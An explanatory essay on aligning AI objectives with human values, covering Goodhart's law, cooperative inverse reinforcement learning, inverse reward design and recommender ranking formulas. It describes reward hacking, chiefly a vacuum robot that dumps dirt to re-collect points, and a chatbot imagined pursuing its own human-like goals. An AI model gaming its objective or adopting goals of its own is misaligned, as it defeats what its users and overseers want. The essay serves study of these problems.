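# Aligning optimization objectives with social values: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the limits of stated objectives

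## Why a stated objective can differ from what people want

An AI system that optimizes an objective chooses its actions to make a number as large as possible, such as points in a game, parcels delivered per hour, or minutes that viewers spend on a site. People supply the number or a rule for calculating it, and that rule is the system's objective, or reward function. A capable system will raise the number in ways its designers never thought of, and some of those ways leave people worse off. The value alignment problem is the problem of making a system's objective match what people want.

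The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one of the earliest warnings about this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Checkers programs that learned from their games could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and a machine that acts faster than people can follow may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

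Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If the owner can watch the machine and stop it, a wrong purpose does little damage, such as a few wasted crates of bottles.

### The vacuum robot

The field's stock example is a vacuuming robot. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on AI, Russell and Norvig (1995) suggested scoring the robot by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, and called the measure plausible. They warned in a footnote that a clever robot would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up for the points. They added that people might still choose this measure because weighing dirt is easier than finding out how clean a floor is. A later edition of the chapter moves the warning into the main text, where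 the robot cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up again. To fix this, that edition awards one point for each clean square of floor at each time step.

A small version of this world has two squares, A and B, with one heap of dirt on each. The robot starts on A. At each step it can move to the other square, suck up the heap under it, dump a heap from its bag onto a clean square, or do nothing. The robot's position and whether each square is dirty give eight possible *states*. The states, the actions, the rule for how each action changes the state, and the reward function together form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

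A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, designers add up the rewards over time, usually with *discounting*: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is then the expected sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. Let γ be 0.9, and compare a policy that cleans both squares and then waits with one that stays on A, sucking and dumping forever.

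| Policy | One point per heap sucked up | One point per clean square after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean both squares, then wait | 1.81 | 18.1 |
| Suck and dump on A forever | 5.26 | 5.26 |

In the first column, the tidy policy earns one point immediately and a second point two steps later, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The dumping policy earns a point every second step forever, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. No policy does better than dumping under that reward function, because after each suck the robot must spend a step moving or dumping before it has dirt under it again. Dumping beats tidying for any discount factor γ strictly between zero and one.

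If the owner cares only about clean squares, the second column is the *true utility*, which is a model's representation of how good an outcome is as judged by the people concerned. The first column is a *proxy*, the objective that the robot actually has and that stands in for true utility. Real owners care about more than clean squares. The later edition suggests a penalty for noise and electricity, then raises a harder case in which one robot does a mediocre job all the time, another cleans energetically but takes long breaks, and the floor is equally clean on average. The textbook leaves the reader to decide which is better. The repaired objective is therefore still a proxy, though a much better one.

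### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original claim that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, which Strathern wrote about examinations in 1997, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo).

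Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is *regressional*. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, picking the cases with the highest measure also favors cases where the noise happened to be high. This happens with any measure that isn't exact. For example, a firm that hires the top scorers on a test gets people who are skilled and also had a good day. They will do a little worse than their scores suggest, but still better than people hired at random.

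*Extremal* failures come from pushing a measure outside the range where it works. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can withstand, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage fails in the storms that matter most. In *causal* failures, the intervention itself breaks the link. If someone uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds enough of them, the windmills change the wind that the model described.

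The *adversarial* kind involves a second party with goals of its own. In the usual example, a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. The vacuum robot's dumping has the same structure. The amount of dirt removed was a fair measure of cleaning as long as the supply of dirt was fixed, but the robot could increase the supply by dumping what it had collected.

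Optimizing an imperfect proxy can be harmless or severely damaging, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) is among the papers that have worked out when each outcome occurs.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Employers had this problem long before programmers did. "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a 1975 paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr, catalogues organizations that do this. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publishing.

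Economists study such cases as the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to act for the principal's benefit. The agent has private wishes, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does, so the principal looks for a pay scheme that gives the agent a self-interested reason to do the right work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the version closest to the vacuum robot, in which the job has several parts and some are harder to measure than others.

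In their model the worker divides effort among tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t), and the employer gains B(t). The employer sees only noisy signals of the effort and pays a wage that rises in proportion to them, at rates α. The best contract makes the following as large as possible:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals, so the last term is the cost of making the worker's income depend on luck. The constraint is that the worker, knowing α, chooses t to suit himself. If his cost depends only on the total attention he gives to the job, a higher rate of pay for one task draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for paying by results on any one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure, and that the best contract can be a fixed wage.

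Holmstrom and Milgrom were responding to a dispute at the time over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics said that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports that criticism. A footnote describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

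### When the agent has no interests of its own

The agents in economic models are people, who have desires that no contract removes, but a vacuum robot does not get tired or need money for rent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) build on this difference in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely from a gap in information, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model, this means that the private cost C and the risk aversion r are both zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when the principal and agent share the same objective, the best outcome needs no incentive pay.

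A fixed wage works as a remedy because a teacher who receives one still teaches, out of pride, habit or a sense of what the job is for. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere has no such motives, so every policy is equally good by its objective, including one that leaves the floor dirty. A human cleaner paid by the kilo of dirt may be tempted to tip the bag out and collect the dirt again, but she knows that this is cheating, while nothing in the robot's objective marks it as such.

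The word "entirely" is also too strong for systems that get their behaviour from training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not satisfy the objective used to train it, and that this objective is at best a proxy for the true one. If so, a designer who knew exactly what people wanted could correct the stated objective, but the trained system would still not satisfy it.

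### Inferring the objective from behaviour

One way to learn what people want is to observe what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and works out a policy that earns more of them. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour, called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), IRL is attractive because nobody has to specify the reward function by hand. A learned reward also applies in more situations than copied actions do. A cleaning policy for two squares is no use in a flat with three, but a reward of one point for each clean square still applies.

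Suppose the robot watches its owner sweep A, walk over to B, sweep B and sit down. If she were earning a point for each heap she swept up, sitting down would be a mistake, because she could have tipped the dirt out and started again. Her behaviour is therefore evidence against the proxy that caused the trouble. It fits a reward of one point per clean square, but it fits other rewards equally well, such as a point only when *both* squares are clean. These two rewards favour the same behaviour in this flat, but not in one where B has a permanent stain. There, cleaning A is still worthwhile under the first reward, while under the second nothing is worth cleaning.

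In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They characterized all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and found that there are many. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the candidates, they used a rule of thumb that prefers a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Two of their three algorithms need the whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed runs. The reward function that the rule of thumb selects is not guaranteed to be the one the person had in mind.

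These methods assume that the person acts optimally. Later methods, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues survey, allow for mistakes by treating people as *noisily rational*. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. These later methods still assume how behaviour relates to reward, and if a person errs more systematically, the algorithm will infer the wrong reward.

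There are three competing views on how to handle the gap between a stated objective and what people want. The first is that a machine should start out unsure of the objective and learn it by working with people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the person and the machine share the person's reward but only the person knows it at the start. The second is that people should state an objective, measure its effects and keep repairing it, much as Russell and Norvig repaired the vacuum robot's. The third is that human values do not fit in a single objective, whether a machine learns it or an engineer writes it. Proponents of these views disagree about whether behaviour reveals what people value, and about how much harm follows when a system optimizes an imperfect objective hard. They also disagree about whether a machine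 that is unsure of its objective will let people correct it, whether anyone can solve CIRL games at a scale that helps real users, and whether one objective can serve people who disagree. Theorems bear on some of these questions, while for others the best evidence comes from platforms that changed what their ranking systems optimize.

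## The view that machines should learn the objective by working with people

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that describes the vacuum robot, thinks that patching objectives one at a time does not fix the underlying mistake. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a *standard model* of AI in which people write down an objective and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics work in much the same way. Russell traces the mistake to applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. People count as intelligent when their actions achieve their objectives, which is reasonable because people are entitled to pursue objectives of their own. Machines are not, so a good machine should be one whose actions achieve people's objectives. The standard model is the special case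 in which someone can state those objectives completely and correctly, which Russell thinks is very unlikely outside artificial settings such as a simulated chessboard.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a dissertation that Russell and Anca Dragan supervised, argues that better engineering does not remove the problem. Better vision software helps when a car crashes because it missed an obstacle, but a recommender that promotes addictive videos is already achieving its objective, and a stronger optimizer would achieve it more fully. Hadfield-Menell expects the damage to grow with capability, because people give more capable systems more consequential work and these systems are better at finding gaps in the objectives their designers wrote.

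Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles. They resemble Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020), but Russell intends them as guidance for designers, not as rules to program into a machine.

The first principle is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and the machine has no goals of its own. The second is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are". The third is that the machine's ultimate source of information about preferences is human behaviour. Behaviour here means any choice between options, so typing an instruction counts as evidence just as making a cup of tea does.

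The second principle is the unusual one. In the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but most still assumed that it knows its objective. Uncertainty about the objective matters when the machine can still learn more about it, because it may then do better to ask, watch or wait. A machine that considers two objectives equally likely and simply optimizes their average has no reason to do any of these. Russell accepts that averaging is enough when no further evidence about the objective can arrive. For him, the main difference between his model and the standard one is therefore that information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. He also argues that such a machine will leave alone the parts of the world whose value it doesn't know, and that it will let people switch it off. Researchers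 have both proved theorems about this last claim and criticized it.

### Two flaws in learning by watching

A designer might use inverse reinforcement learning to have a machine watch people, infer their reward function and then act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two flaws in this plan in the 2016 paper that introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

A robot that watches a person get coffee in the morning will learn that coffee has a high reward. If it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Designers can avoid this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing her reward and having it learn what that reward is by observing her. When it learns that she wants coffee, it will bring her some.

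Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that language models bring this flaw back. Companies train them to imitate what people write, and people write in pursuit of goals, so a model that imitates people well is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them as its own. Russell's example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, an ordinary human goal that is deviant in a machine. The argument relies on a goal-driven imitator being the simplest explanation of goal-driven text, and it does not establish how often models acquire such goals.

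The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were there to learn from her. Someone teaching a newcomer to make coffee instead explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is and warns what happens to a pot left on the heating plate. The newcomer asks what the button with the steam symbol does and makes a few bad cups. Standard IRL does not account for any of this. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that using IRL on a shared task is equivalent to assuming that the person chooses her actions in isolation.

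### The game

To repair both flaws, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person and the machine as two players who receive the same reward. They call the machine the robot, while later work calls it the *assistant* and the game an *assistance game*. The table lists the parts of a CIRL game, using their example of a person and an assistant making office supplies. Each pair of numbers gives paperclips first and staples second.

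| Element | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | the supplies the person owns, and the round |
| Aᴴ | the person's actions | make (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0) |
| Aᴿ | the assistant's actions | make (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0) |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | add the new items, go to the next round |
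| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward both players receive, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ per paperclip, 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | the probability of each starting state and θ | every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, so both rounds count in full |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. The person sees θ and the assistant does not, though both know P₀. In each round, both observe the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the true θ, and each sees the other's action. The next state is then drawn from T. The assistant's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so it cannot infer θ from the rewards it receives.

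The definition doesn't require the person to teach or the assistant to learn, but both have reason to because they share a reward. She gains when the assistant knows more about θ, and the assistant gains by finding out. The assumption that both players know P₀ is odd. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked why a person who simply has her own θ should know a probability distribution over it, and suggested treating P₀ as the assistant's prior belief. That reading fits a real user better, but she then has to guess what her assistant believes.

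### Paperclips and staples

In the office-supplies game, the person works alone in the first round and the assistant works alone in the second. The game is easiest to solve by starting with the second round.

By the second round the assistant will get no more information, so Russell's exception applies and it can safely average over its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in such two-phase games, once learning is over, the best policy maximizes reward for the mean of that belief. If the mean is m, making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), making 90 paperclips is worth 90m, and making 50 of each is worth 50. The mixed batch is best when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

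Suppose the person takes the largest immediate reward in the first round, as IRL assumes. Two staples earn her 2(1 − θ), two paperclips earn 2θ, and one of each earns 1, so she makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this behaviour treats two staples as evidence that θ is below 0.5. The mean of its belief is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. After two paperclips it makes 90 paperclips, and after one of each it makes 50 of each.

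A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. Suppose she knows how the assistant will interpret what she makes. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02 in her own round, and the assistant then makes 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns 1 and the assistant makes a mixed batch worth 50, so she loses 0.02 in her own round but gains 4.1 in the assistant's.

For what values of θ is this worthwhile? On the staple side, two staples lead to a total of

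2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

while one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. The two are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, about 0.554. Between those values she should make one of each. The assistant has no reason to change its policy in response, because the mean of its belief after seeing one of each is still 0.5, and after two staples it is about 0.22. Each player is now doing the best possible given what the other does.

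This example proves the theorem that in some games, the person's best response to an assistant that expects expert demonstrations is to give a non-expert one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to do this, and note that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs.

The differences in reward in this example are small, however. Averaged over all values of θ, the total reward is 69 with expert demonstrations, 69.27 with teaching, and 69.28 if the assistant knows θ from the beginning. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all the reward lost to the assistant's ignorance, but that loss was less than half a percent of the total.

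Another reviewer asked whether the result depends on the person and the assistant having different abilities. In this example it does. If the assistant had only the person's three options, the totals would be 4(1 − θ) for staples and 2 for a mixture, and the person would have no reason to depart from the expert choice. The mixture is attractive because the assistant can make 100 items as a mixture but only 90 of a single kind.

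### Why a single planner can solve the game

In larger games, nobody can find the best pair of policies by hand. Problems in which several players share a goal but observe different things are called *decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes*. They are extremely hard to solve in general, and algorithms for them take doubly exponential time, because each player builds up a private history of observations and a joint plan has to allow for every history the other players might have had.

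A CIRL game has only one private fact, θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single agent acts step by step without seeing the whole state.

A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator names an action for the assistant and gives the person a rule, such as "make two staples if your θ is below 0.4, two paperclips if it is above 0.6, and otherwise one of each". She applies the rule to her own θ. Because only θ is hidden from the coordinator, each hidden state of the POMDP is a pair (s, θ), and there are |S|·|Θ| of them. If θ could take 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there would be 11 hidden states for each state of the world. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns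 the same reward.

The same construction implies that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The coordinator knows which rule the person is following, so if she makes two staples, the coordinator can rule out every θ for which the rule prescribes something else. In a POMDP, the probabilities of the hidden states contain everything from the past that matters for future decisions. The assistant sees the same states and actions as the coordinator, so it can work out the same probabilities. It can therefore forget that its owner made staples on Monday once it has used that to update its belief about θ.

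The reduction shrinks the state space but enlarges the action space. With three possible actions and 11 values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3¹¹ = 177,147 rules at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the reduced problem may still be very hard. Later researchers found faster methods. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game and proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable reward. Russell said in 2024 that assistance games were some distance from replacing products such as ChatGPT.

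A real kitchen or office also has no coordinator. The reduction finds the best two players could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned her θ, but designers can program only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call central control of both players clearly infeasible, though they think the solutions might help train people to be better teachers.

### Teaching a simulated assistant

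Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steers a robot along a path while the assistant watches. In the second half, the assistant starts from a random square and steers alone. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a known point on the map, and θ is the list of weights.

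An expert demonstrator goes directly to the best area and stays there, so the assistant finds out where that area is and little else. The teaching demonstrator picks the path τ that makes the following as large as possible:

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the total of each feature along the path, and the first term is the reward the path earns. The second term is a penalty for differing from φ_θ, the totals the assistant would expect from someone with weights θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will sacrifice to be informative. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the teaching path visits both valuable areas, and the assistant infers a much more accurate map of the reward.

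The experiment ran both demonstrators on 500 random values of θ. Its main measure was *regret*, the reward lost because the assistant acts on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Teaching led to lower regret and closer estimates on two measures, with both 3 and 10 features, and these differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). But the teacher was a program that knew exactly which algorithm the assistant used, and one reviewer objected that the paper had no experiment with real data. Another asked whether the expert did badly only because the assistant saw a single path.

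A follow-up varied how rational the assistant assumed the person to be. Regret was lowest when it assumed she was moderately rational. If the assistant assumes that she moves at random, it can learn nothing from her path. If it assumes that she is perfectly rational, many values of θ lead to the same best path, so it cannot tell which of them is hers. If it assumes that she makes some errors, a path can be more likely under one θ than under another.

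Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out exactly how the assumption of perfect rationality can trap a person. She and an assistant are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will place one more. The first shape needs both blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. She wants the first shape, so she puts her block at the side. An assistant that assumes she is an expert working alone reasons that people who want the first shape always do this, and people who want the second do it half the time. If b was its prior probability for the first shape, Bayes' rule now gives

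b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the new probability is one third, so the assistant still bets on the second shape and puts its block on top. If she had put her own block on top instead, the assistant would have put its block at the side and still completed the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get the shape she wants, however rational the assistant takes her to be.

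The trap disappears if both players think one step further. Someone who wants the second shape does slightly better by starting on top, because the assistant is then less likely to misplace its own block. A block at the side therefore signals the first shape, and an assistant that understands this becomes certain that the person wants it. Neither player gives up any reward. The person and the assistant have the same moves, so teaching can matter even without the difference in abilities that the office-supplies game relies on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives optimal play whenever every goal has its own signalling action and signalling loses no reward, but many games do not meet those conditions.

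Psychologists had already studied this kind of reasoning between human teachers and learners. A *pedagogic* teacher picks examples with the learner's inferences in mind, and a *pragmatic* learner interprets them as deliberately chosen. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) added both to the CIRL game and tested them in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the assistant believes she wants salad. At her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic assistant infers that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, and switches to soup. An assistant using standard IRL fails to infer what she wants from the same wait.

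They then computed how often the team cooks the right one of four meals when the person's choices are more or less noisy. A higher β means a more rational person.

| Person | Standard IRL | Pedagogic person, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large compared with the half a percent at stake in the office, but for the noisiest person neither method does much better than picking one of the four meals at random. All the figures come from solving the game mathematically, with both players following the same model.

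Teaching can backfire if the players follow different models. Fisac and colleagues describe a red button and a blue button used to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colours feels natural, but the reverse convention works just as well if both players expect it. In a related game, Hadfield-Menell shows that a person and an assistant who use actions purely as a code can learn as fast as possible, but can do arbitrarily badly if the person encodes with one scheme and the assistant decodes with another.

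An assistant can also create situations in which a person's behaviour is more informative. In the earlier example, the owner's sweeping fitted two rewards equally well, one for each clean square and one only for having both clean. The assistant could keep the door to B shut one evening while both squares are dirty. The owner will still sweep A if she values each clean square, but not if she cares only about having both clean. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study assistants that do this in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*. In their mazes, the assistant decides which doors to unlock, and the person then finds the best route she can. They show that the assistant can learn her reward function efficiently when its choices have enough effect on her surroundings, and their simulated assistants estimated it much better than standard IRL did. A drawback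 for the owner is that she cannot get to square B that evening.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

Most designers will keep writing reward functions, since that is the way they know to program these systems. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that writing a reward function is human behaviour like any other, so a machine can treat it as evidence about what the designer wants.

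A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only grass, dirt and the target, and it works. The robot then operates in a world that also contains lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function has no sensible value for it, and a robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

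The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour *in the environment she had in mind*. Let w* be the weights that her true utility gives to features such as terrain types, let w̃ be the weights she wrote down, and let M̃ be the training environment. Write φ̃ for the average amount of each feature that a robot encounters when it optimizes w̃ in M̃. The assumption is then

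P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

where a larger β means a better designer. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability that some candidate w is the true one:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)] · P(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, so that a candidate isn't favoured merely because every proxy scores well under it. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues use approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave in M̃ under w̃, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations, and runs IRL on them.

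There was no lava in training, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy Alice might have written. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), and the robot's belief about lava stays the same as its prior. The robot has learned that Alice dislikes grass and that her reward function gives no information about lava.

The robot still has to decide where to drive. Acting on the mean, as the assistant does in the second round of the office-supplies game, would not help, because if the prior treats good lava and bad lava as equally likely, the mean weight is zero and the robot drives through. In the 2017 paper, the robot therefore samples several candidates from its belief and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. This caution is an addition to the inference, and it makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including, in an example from Hadfield-Menell,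 Milli and colleagues, a giant pot of gold.

A robot that plans for the worst case also needs a reference point. The vacuum robot's designer might have written "one point per heap sucked up" while testing a robot that could not dump dirt. A reward for clean squares would have led to the same behaviour in that test, so the robot should consider both rewards plausible. Once it can dump, tidying is worth 1.81 under the first reward and 18.1 under the second, while sucking and dumping forever is worth 5.26 under both. A cautious robot would choose to dump, because 5.26 is better than tidying's worst case of 1.81. If it instead measures each policy against the behaviour its designer saw in testing, which was tidying, then tidying scores zero under both rewards, while dumping gains 3.45 under the first and loses about 12.8 under the second. The cautious choice is then to tidy. Hadfield-Menell,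 Milli and colleagues tried several reference points and found that the behaviour from training worked best, but they warn that the right choice will probably depend on the situation.

The experiments used training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps that were about 5% lava. They measured how often the robot touched lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, inverse reward design reliably kept it off the lava, while a robot that followed the stated reward literally often went in. Inverse reward design also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no lava indicator. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

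Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues note other limits. Their method can be expected to work only if the robot's candidate reward functions include one close to the true reward. Their error model assumes that designers make random mistakes, but real mistakes may be biased. Their reward functions are also linear in the features. The method in a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), requires only that a computer can do approximate Bayesian inference over the candidates.

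The dissertation by Hadfield-Menell also reports tests with real people. Thirty participants set sliders to write reward functions for five grid maps. In one condition they had to find a single reward function that worked on all five maps at once. In the other they wrote one for each map separately, and the software combined the five by multiplying the evidence from each:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃₅) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃₅ | w, M̃₅)

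Writing the reward functions separately took less time and led to less regret on 100 new maps. Participants rated it 5.49 on average for speed and ease, against 2.35 for the joint method. Results were similar in a second study, in which 60 participants programmed a robot arm to move around a table, a vase and a person. But in further grid tests, the time saved was not significant with three, seven or nine maps, and regret did not fall significantly when only a few reward functions produced the right path on each map.

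Participants in these studies reproduced a path that the experimenters showed them, because scoring their answers required a known true reward. The results are evidence that people can express a given objective more easily one situation at a time. It is harder to test whether they could do the same for their own wishes.

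## The view that objectives should be stated, measured and repaired

Hadfield-Menell's participants wrote reward functions, and software then inferred what they had probably meant. Companies that run large ranking systems usually skip this inference. Their engineers write an objective, measure its effects on users, and change it when the results are bad.

In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and universities, Jonathan Stray argues that companies should choose their metrics deliberately. Software already optimizes what billions of people see, so a company that declines to choose a better metric keeps the one it has. Stray expects any attempt to optimize for happiness by numbers to involve mistakes, but he considers doing nothing a mistake too. He also thinks today's systems are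 much easier to align than a future general intelligence would be, because engineers can watch how a deployed system behaves and change its objective. Wiener's factory owner, for example, would have kept his business if he had checked his sales figures and lowered the machine's target.

Outsiders can also dispute a written objective. A regulator can ask why a reply counts for 27 times as much as a like, and the company can defend the number or change it. An assistant's probability distribution over θ, inferred from one user's habits, is harder to dispute in this way.

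### How a ranking system scores a post

The systems that choose posts, videos or songs for each user are called recommender systems, and most share a design that Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. After moderators and their software remove banned items, a fast algorithm picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower one gives each candidate a score, and a last pass reorders the top of the list, for example to stop one topic from filling the page. At its core, the score is usually a weighted sum:

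S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this item in a particular way, such as liking it, replying to it or watching to the end. Each w is the number of points that response is worth. Companies often add other signals, such as the credibility of the source. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define *engagement* as behaviour in normal use that the operator thinks correlates with value to someone, which makes it a proxy by definition.

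In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish its ranking formula. A reply was worth 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, among other weights. Suppose a user's candidate posts include a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's jibe at a political party. The probabilities below are invented. The last column lowers the reply weight to 5 and keeps everything else the same.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply = 13.5 | Score, reply = 5 |
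|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0.335 | 0.250 |
| Political jibe | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0.450 | 0.195 |

The jibe ranks first under the 2023 weights, because its replies alone earn 0.405 points, but the photo ranks first under the lower reply weight. The order flips when a reply is worth 7.75 points, even if the user and the posts stay the same. X made the same cut, from 13.5 to 5, in the weights it published in August 2026, and has revised its weights since.

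Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the formula combines predictions of how a user will react, which data can show to be wrong, with weights for how much each reaction is worth, which are the platform's judgement. This separation is a large part of the appeal of explicit objectives, because people can argue about the weights without understanding the neural network that makes the predictions.

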